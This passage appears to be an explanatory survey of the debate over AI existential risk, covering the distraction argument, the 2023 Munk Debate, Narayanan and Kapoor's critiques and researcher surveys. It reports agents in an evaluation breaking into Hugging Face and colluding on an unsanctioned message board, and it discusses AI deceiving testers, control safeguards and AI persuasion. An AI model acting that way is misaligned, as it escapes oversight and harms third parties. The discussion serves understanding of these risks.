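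Only one result favours the distraction argument: in Study 2, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed significance. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. A distraction effect on individuals is probably either absent or too small and unstable for these experiments to detect, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

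*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and took the study to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But the experiments tested only what members of the public think after reading a few headlines, not how legislators, editors or heads of funding agencies choose between priorities. A participant can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a funding agency cannot give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accordingly treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether the worry diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

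Other evidence suggests that talking about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public engagement. In their message tests, concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Budgets and legislation

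Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that institutions had been distracted and found few. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and funding for ethics organisations, had held steady or grown. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does.

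One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper's evidence would be incomplete whoever had written it, because funding for ethics can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe that alternative. California's legislators spent time on the catastrophic-risk bill even though it never became law.

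Safety research makes up an estimated 1–3% of AI publications, so it cannot have displaced much AI research overall. It could still have displaced other work on AI's effects on society if the two compete for the same small budgets. Grant records from before and after 2022 would test this better than opinion surveys.

Some organisations have tried to prevent such displacement. In March 2024 a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, wrote to the US government about its new AI Safety Institute, asking for a broad view of safety so that new concerns would not overshadow well-known harms, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers,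 as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

The claim that companies benefit is harder to assess because companies have taken different sides. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Swoboda and colleagues add that warning the public about one's own product is a risky way to avoid regulation. That is true in general, but a law that applies only to future systems costs a company nothing today, so an executive could support one to look responsible without spending anything.

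### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Many people on both sides reply that it's possible to address both AI's current harms and existential risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the doctoral students Brauner and Chan argued that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The measures the *Stochastic Parrots* authors demanded could help with both. An inspector who can see a company's training data and model design can look for racial bias and dangerous capabilities. Companies that are liable for what their systems do have a reason to test for either.

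Present harms may also make existential risks worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI systems already in use could increase these risks without any machine escaping control. When Dori-Hacohen criticised the pause letter, she gave climate change as an example and said that AI does not need human-level intelligence to aggravate such dangers. If synthetic media flooded the news and people could not agree on basic facts, their society would find it harder to respond to climate change or a pandemic.

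Work on present harms and work on existential risk sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction argument, give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This helps with present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to stop a capable system from pursuing the wrong goals. A laboratory that could fund only one team would have to choose between the two kinds of work.

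Laws aimed at extreme risks raise a similar problem. They usually cover only the largest or most capable models, but the software that rejects a job applicant or flags a welfare claim may be small and simple. Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as harmful. A legislature can pass a separate law for those systems only if it has time.

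People have also argued about what the term "AI safety" should cover. Nelson and others wanted it to include harms such as discrimination. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana called this a "purposeful confusion of terms" and insisted that saving civilisation was different from correcting bias in generated pictures. Both sides stood to gain, because governments were setting up safety institutes and the definition would help determine whose research those institutes funded.

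### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Some recent versions of the argument take existential risk more seriously than those of 2023 did. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomed policymakers' shift away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris, and said that most time and energy should go to more urgent problems. But it also said that policymakers must understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining the field by catastrophe, because this ignores what catastrophic and lesser harms have in common and shuts out useful experts. It proposes judging safety research by how much harm it prevents, which leaves room for work on extinction.

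The *International AI Safety Report*, on which critics such as Narayanan have worked, left bias, privacy and copyright to other assessments in its 2026 edition, giving the distraction argument a new example. This division of labour is sensible if governments read the other assessments as closely, but otherwise it is the kind of shift in official attention that *Stochastic Parrots* warned about. The Paris summit moved in the opposite direction, however, and the 2026 review of anthropomorphism still calls the question of distraction contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social, political and environmental harms less visible.

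## Why do other academics call the worry hype or bad science?

Some academics doubt that AI could cause human extinction, or doubt the evidence for it, while those who call the warnings a distraction can still believe in the danger. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, have argued that today's methods lack something that a dangerously intelligent system would need. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that nobody can calculate a probability of extinction that governments should act on. They also expect AI to spread slowly and to stay as controllable as earlier technologies.

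These objections are independent of one another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so evidence of rapid progress weakens their case much less than it weakens Mitchell's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* similarly distinguishes people who regard AI as an overhyped "mirage" from those who regard it as a powerful but manageable "normal technology".

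### The Munk Debate of June 2023

In mid-June 2023 LeCun called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). A week later he and Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series (Munk Debates, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*). Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*).

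Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The table condenses the summary of the positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). Von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5–20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
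| How likely is an existential catastrophe? | Above 10% | No figure | About as likely as one from an asteroid | Negligible |
| Would superhuman AI seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| What about malicious users? | An existential risk | An existential risk | Good people will have better AI | AI will not make existing threats much worse |

Von Wendt at first reported Bengio's estimate of the risk as 10–50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

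The two sceptics held different positions. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, while LeCun expected superhuman AI and trusted engineers to keep it under control. Mitchell also thought that worrying about extinction drew attention away from present harms, and LeCun thought that too much caution would stifle innovation.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion that AI poses an existential threat, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. An early count showed 61% in favour, and the official result was 64%. The sceptics won because their share of the vote had risen, though most voters still agreed with the motion.

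Munk Debates puts the swing at three percentage points, and Global Nerdy, a technology blog, puts it at four, probably because of rounding. Either figure is weak evidence of persuasion, because nobody has published how many people voted by email. If 500 people had voted that way, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would have been about four points. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals can't show this because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

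Nobody asked the voters for their reasons either, so any account of which arguments persuaded them is partly guesswork. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's blunt dismissals made LeCun look moderate, and that everyone already knew her points, such as that people have always feared new technology. One commenter on his post thought the sceptics had the best arguments, including that AI may help with other existential risks and that intelligence does not bring a craving for power. But the commenter still moved towards Bengio, who had pointed out that language models had improved faster than most people expected, which left less time to adapt.

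Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really want. Another commenter regretted that Mitchell's opponents had not given the standard answer, that a machine could understand people's wishes perfectly and still not care about them. This answer relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis is probably true, but as a third commenter noted, it establishes only that such a machine is possible and gives little indication of how likely anyone is to build one.

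### What today's methods can produce

LeCun predicted during the debate that large language models would soon become obsolete, according to one of von Wendt's commenters. Most respondents to a later poll of AAAI members also doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to human-level AI.

The best support for such doubts is that tests leave out much of the work people do in their jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam rewards retrieving and applying memorised information, which is what language models do best, while much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer. They add that AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, and neglected neural networks for decades. If researchers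 have now settled on another wrong design, test scores could rise for years without anyone building a generally capable machine.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio agreed that the language models of the time reasoned and planned worse than people. But he thought it irrelevant that they "just predict the next word", because the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals. Programs such as AlphaGo already planned better than people in narrow domains such as the board game Go, so the missing breakthrough might be to combine that ability with a language model's broad knowledge. Nobody could say when this would happen, and laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place.

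Bengio also argued that AI could become dangerous without having every human ability. A system that matched the best AI researchers would be enough, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break. Those copies could design better systems, which would design better ones still, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Evidence from 2026 supports Bengio on capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about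 every 3.6 months.

AI has also settled famous open problems. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

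These results are very hard to reconcile with Mitchell's expectation that AI would remain subhuman for a long time, or with the idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read. LeCun's prediction that such models would soon be obsolete has also failed so far. The complaint about tests holds up better, because a computer can check a proof and METR's longest horizons are for tasks with checkable answers. METR also finds progress on tasks that are hard to score, but those results are necessarily less certain.

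None of this refutes LeCun's claim that engineers will keep powerful systems under control. A model's ability to prove theorems does not show that it tends to resist people. According to Axios, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

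### Whether anyone can calculate the probability of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing government policy on p(doom). They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to probabilities for one-off events in general. But they say governments owe people a justification before restricting their freedom, so a forecaster whose number is used to support a restriction should be able to convince a sceptic. They consider the possible ways a forecaster could do this.

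Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they rely on how often similar events have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form the "reference class". Even an unusual political event, such as a Greek exit from the euro, has a rough reference class, in this case other countries' withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

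A deductive estimate starts from a trusted model of how something works. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk this way, although no large impact has occurred in recorded history. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would ruin agriculture by darkening the sky. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less certain, and the estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

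That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They take their evidence from what they consider the best exercise of this kind, a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well for political events, spent months trying to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100:

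| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Their written explanations contained the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer, and almost no quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record could not show whose guess to trust, because scoring systems barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below a floor ε of 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor changes only a fraction ε of the second forecaster's forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it adds about ε to the loss on each of those forecasts, which raises the average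 loss over all events by about ε². Detecting such a small difference amid the random variation in scores would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The example assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and something like a hundred thousand forecasts might be enough. That is still far more than anyone makes, so a forecaster who is excellent on elections could overstate the risk of extinction a hundredfold without anyone finding out.

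Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score encourages higher estimates too, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof.

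A commenter on the essay pointed out that uncertainty about the risk is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is unclear how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why governments should not also look for policies that do some good if the risk is high.

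Bengio also accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk, but he denies that this is a reason to treat it as zero. He compares experts' estimates to economists' long-term predictions, which are too weak to determine policy alone but still useful. Because the possible loss is so great, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Better forecasts would not settle his disagreement with the Princeton authors, which is mainly about who bears the burden of proof. They place it on people who want to restrict AI, while he places it on people who want to build it without restrictions.

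Both essays discuss Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in claims that extinction is so bad that preventing it must always come first. Bengio replies that 5%, the median answer in the 2023 ESPAI survey, is not a tiny probability, but this assumes the survey figures are meaningful, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should be ignored. His better reply is that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, because AI could also cause many disasters that are finite and still unacceptable.

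The wide range of estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths, which is ample reason to research the danger. That risk would not obviously justify halting AI development, which could also cause deaths by delaying new medicines.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus also defended forecasting, arguing that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for milestones such as test results or effects on jobs, but they deny that success with milestones shows any skill at predicting extinction.

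A second comment on their essay argued that estimates of AI risk are ambiguous in a way that better forecasting would not fix. An estimate of the risk from asteroids can leave out human efforts to deflect them. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable as a normal part of development. A p(doom) of 10% could mean 10% if people do nothing more about safety, or 10% after everything they are likely to do, and the appropriate response differs between the two.

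The public has also had trouble interpreting these numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and many people thought his post was a blunder or marketing. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside a lab can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a safety engineer's warning about an aircraft.

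AI's progress in 2026 barely weakens this objection. Proofs and time horizons make it more plausible that someone will build superhuman AI, but they do not provide a reference class for what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor later described catastrophe from misaligned AI as a "speculative" risk, meaning one whose true probability may turn out to be zero. Their example was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the question. Their opponents can use the same example, because astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring.

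### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* is the most developed academic alternative to the forecasts of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and people gradually changing how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

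They find similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are serious. Of about fifty systems that make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, most use decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

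Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They argue that a system has to turn its capabilities into power before people can lose control of it. Researchers who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can prevent this, so they concentrate on giving the system the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on denying it power. Engineers can give software only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of such supervision.

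Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that such a system would have to prove itself on smaller tasks long before anyone gave it real authority, and that no one would give more authority to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly. A system might also behave well during tests and wait for a chance to misbehave, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to detect it.

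Bengio doubts that companies have enough reason to solve such problems and, like Russell in 2019, cites the record of fossil-fuel firms. He also repeats his 2019 argument that more powerful agents exploit gaps in rules more easily, now comparing a superhuman system to a team of lawyers looking for loopholes. *AI as Normal Technology* relies on regulators where market pressure fails, but concedes that they acted too slowly on social media. It explicitly leaves out military AI, a large gap in an argument that people will keep AI away from dangerous decisions.

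The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, made a more basic criticism in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's limits no longer apply. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent this, because an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as it has trained them.

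*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a slower pace. In its model, a researcher with intelligence β picks the most useful available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the ideas are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)*r*. A researcher with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however rare useful ideas are. Each idea also needs an experiment, which takes both researchers equally long.

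Luuk's model illustrates the bottleneck but does not show that it exists. He assumes that intelligence helps only with choosing ideas, which rules out an AI system that invents faster experiments. In his simulations, a perfect researcher took about 95 times as long in a physical domain as in a digital one, mostly because Luuk had set each physical test to take 100 times as long. He acknowledges that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital domains, and much of AI research is digital.

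Events in 2026 have also tested the claim that unsafe systems will fail early and harmlessly. In July, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people discovered the problem and that it did not become a catastrophe. But the harm happened during the testing that was supposed to prevent it, and it did not depend on any company adopting the agents.

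Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result counts against the prediction but doesn't quite refute it, because *AI as Normal Technology* had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so donating may not be against their interests.

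### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors listed eleven points of agreement. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

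They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if anyone built and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, because they think strong AGI would need long experience in the real world and could not emerge from a laboratory. They had acknowledged elsewhere that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurred.

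On safety, both sides accepted that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. They wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to keep current systems from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They supported outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and thought that a rapid burst of AI progress in secret could be catastrophic. They differed mainly over what would happen with strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that other safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

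Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore much less dismissive than LeCun, who called the worry "preposterously ridiculous". They dispute how fast AI will become dangerous and whether ordinary safeguards will hold, but they do not say the risk can be ignored.

The joint text also forecast that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". This has already proved wrong in mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. One of its models found the argument, and people then confirmed it. Both camps had accepted the forecast, so both underestimated the pace. The error does more damage to the view that progress will be gradual, since *AI 2027* had already predicted a sharp acceleration.

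### The sceptics' position in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their views in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but not of the risks. Thompson had noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

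They stressed that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because criminals can use AI without the reorganisation that companies need to adopt it. They expect a rough transition that will endanger poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. They still oppose restricting access to powerful models, because competitors catch up within months and governments would need ever more control over research to maintain the restrictions. They prefer what they call resilience, which includes finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

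Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that the same defences would help against a misaligned system. Like the criminal, such a system would not need to wait for slow adoption, so the argument that people will stay in control now depends heavily on how well the defences work. Kapoor and Narayanan can cite decades of experience in which defenders used automated tools to find flaws before human attackers did. Bengio doubts that this experience applies to an attacker more capable than the defenders, and *AI 2027* expresses the same doubt.

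## What do surveys taken since 2024 show?

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, a group of social scientists at University College London (UCL) distrusted surveys that ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe. They objected that asking for one assumes AI researchers have special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In the summer of 2024, the group instead asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words. About 3% named existential risk. This result is compatible with ESPAI, even though the typical respondent there gave extinction a 5% chance and many gave it far more.

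### How the UCL survey worked

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes what the team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, without offering payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started it, of whom 5,318 finished. The analysis covers 4,260 responses.

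Most respondents were academics, with 77% working at universities or research organisations. Of all respondents, 71% had a doctorate and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. But the sample is broader than ESPAI's, because anyone who had posted a paper in these subjects could be invited, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The sample also underrepresents some countries. The questionnaire was only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China, compared with 25% in the United States.

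According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% of these researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. But four in ten of the researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

### What the researchers said they worried about

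The survey's open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 non-blank answers. The table shows some of the categories O'Donovan and colleagues sorted them into.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
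| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Lost work and fewer openings |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from algorithms |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
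| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, and more researchers complained about hype than about extinction.

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it was unhelpful, so they read the answers themselves. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and applied them to the whole set. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the published shares add up to about 137%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories but thinks that reading the answers revealed distinctions that software would have missed.

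Separating "existential risk" from "alignment and control" took a lot of that judgment. O'Donovan and colleagues give a short description and a sample answer for each category, but no rule for choosing between these two. The sample answer for existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", and the one for alignment and control is about making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". Judging by these samples, answers that named the disaster counted as existential risk, and answers that named the technical problem behind it counted as alignment and control. A researcher who wrote only that people would lose control of AI could have been put in either category, or in both.

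The headline figure depends on which categories are counted. Together, the two categories cover 7.4% of respondents if no answer was in both, and 4.0% if they overlapped as much as possible. Some answers in other categories express the same fear. The sample answer under "disempowerment" predicts the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which is close to ESPAI's wording for an existential catastrophe. Adding that category, "advanced AI" and "safety" raises the maximum to 12.0%, so even on the widest count nearly nine in ten respondents named something else. The published 3% is still probably too low as a count of researchers whose greatest worry was loss of control of AI or human extinction caused by it.

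The largest category, malicious use, is also ambiguous. Karanam notes that few of the researchers who gave this answer described a specific case. One person who wrote about bad actors may have meant fraudulent emails, and another an engineered virus that could kill millions. Some were explicit, including the respondent who gave the sample answer, who worried about what people would do with much "more 'stupid' AI" rather than about a superintelligent machine going rogue.

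### How 3% and 5% can both be right

A professor could give a typical answer in ESPAI and, without contradicting herself, be among the 97% of UCL survey respondents who did not mention existential risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that AI-generated falsehoods will distort elections in her country within ten years. ESPAI asks for the probability of extinction, so she would answer 5%. The UCL survey asks what one thing worries her most, and she would answer "fake news", because it is nearly certain and has already begun.

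Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. Ninety-seven worry more about something else, as the professor does, and three worry most about extinction because nobody could recover from it. An ESPAI survey of this group would produce a median probability of 5%, and a UCL survey would find that 3% of researchers named existential risk. If all hundred doubled their estimates to 10% without changing what worried them most, the ESPAI median would double and the UCL figure would stay at 3%.

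When respondents to the UCL survey chose from a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives, 77% selected misinformation, according to Tech Brew. Only 8.8% named it in answer to the open question, which asked about one worry. The lower figure doesn't mean that the other respondents are unconcerned about misinformation, and answers to the open question could understate concern about existential risk in the same way.

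Karanam's title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not", but the survey shows only that few of them regard it as the main problem. ESPAI found much the same in 2023, when a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh among eleven worrying scenarios. For people who object that extinction receives too much attention, this is useful evidence about researchers' priorities, but it is poor evidence that researchers consider extinction impossible or negligible, because they were not asked whether it is.

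O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers about misuse and jobs fit that view, but 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some who agreed may have had a distant future in mind. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% compared with 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%).

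Karanam reports that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. She also thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche in Silicon Valley into more mainstream discussion of AI, even though few researchers put the danger first.

### Surveys about AGI, benefits and regulation

AAAI, the professional association whose fellows Etzioni polled in 2016, recently published a poll of 475 people that included a related question. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question concerned only one route to AGI, but people often cite the result against the worry about extinction. A respondent could doubt scaling and still expect someone to invent a better method within a few years. That would also explain how most AAAI respondents could doubt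 scaling while half of the UCL respondents thought AGI inevitable, although the two surveys had different respondents.

The result has also become harder to interpret. The companies whose systems proved famous conjectures in 2026 had both enlarged their models and changed how they trained them, and respondents could disagree about whether that counts as scaling up current approaches.

When choosing between two priorities in the AAAI poll, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and the other 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. This suggests that most do not think AGI is worth reaching whatever the risks. However, the wording favoured the cautious answer, because few people would argue for an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit.

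Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about the technology's effects on society and compared them with the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the result:

| Attitude to AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
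| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambivalent" here describes people who perceive both high risks and high benefits, not people who are undecided. They were the largest group among the scientists. ESPAI found a similar mixture of hope and worry in 2023, and the agreement between two differently designed surveys makes it more likely that the mixture is real. But Bao and her colleagues studied social impacts in general, so a scientist could be in the ambivalent group because of worries about surveillance or unemployment and never have thought about extinction.

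In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the public's views with those of 1,013 people it called AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. The UCL survey found a similar gap between experts and the public on AI's benefits, but much less disagreement about its harms. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: misinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

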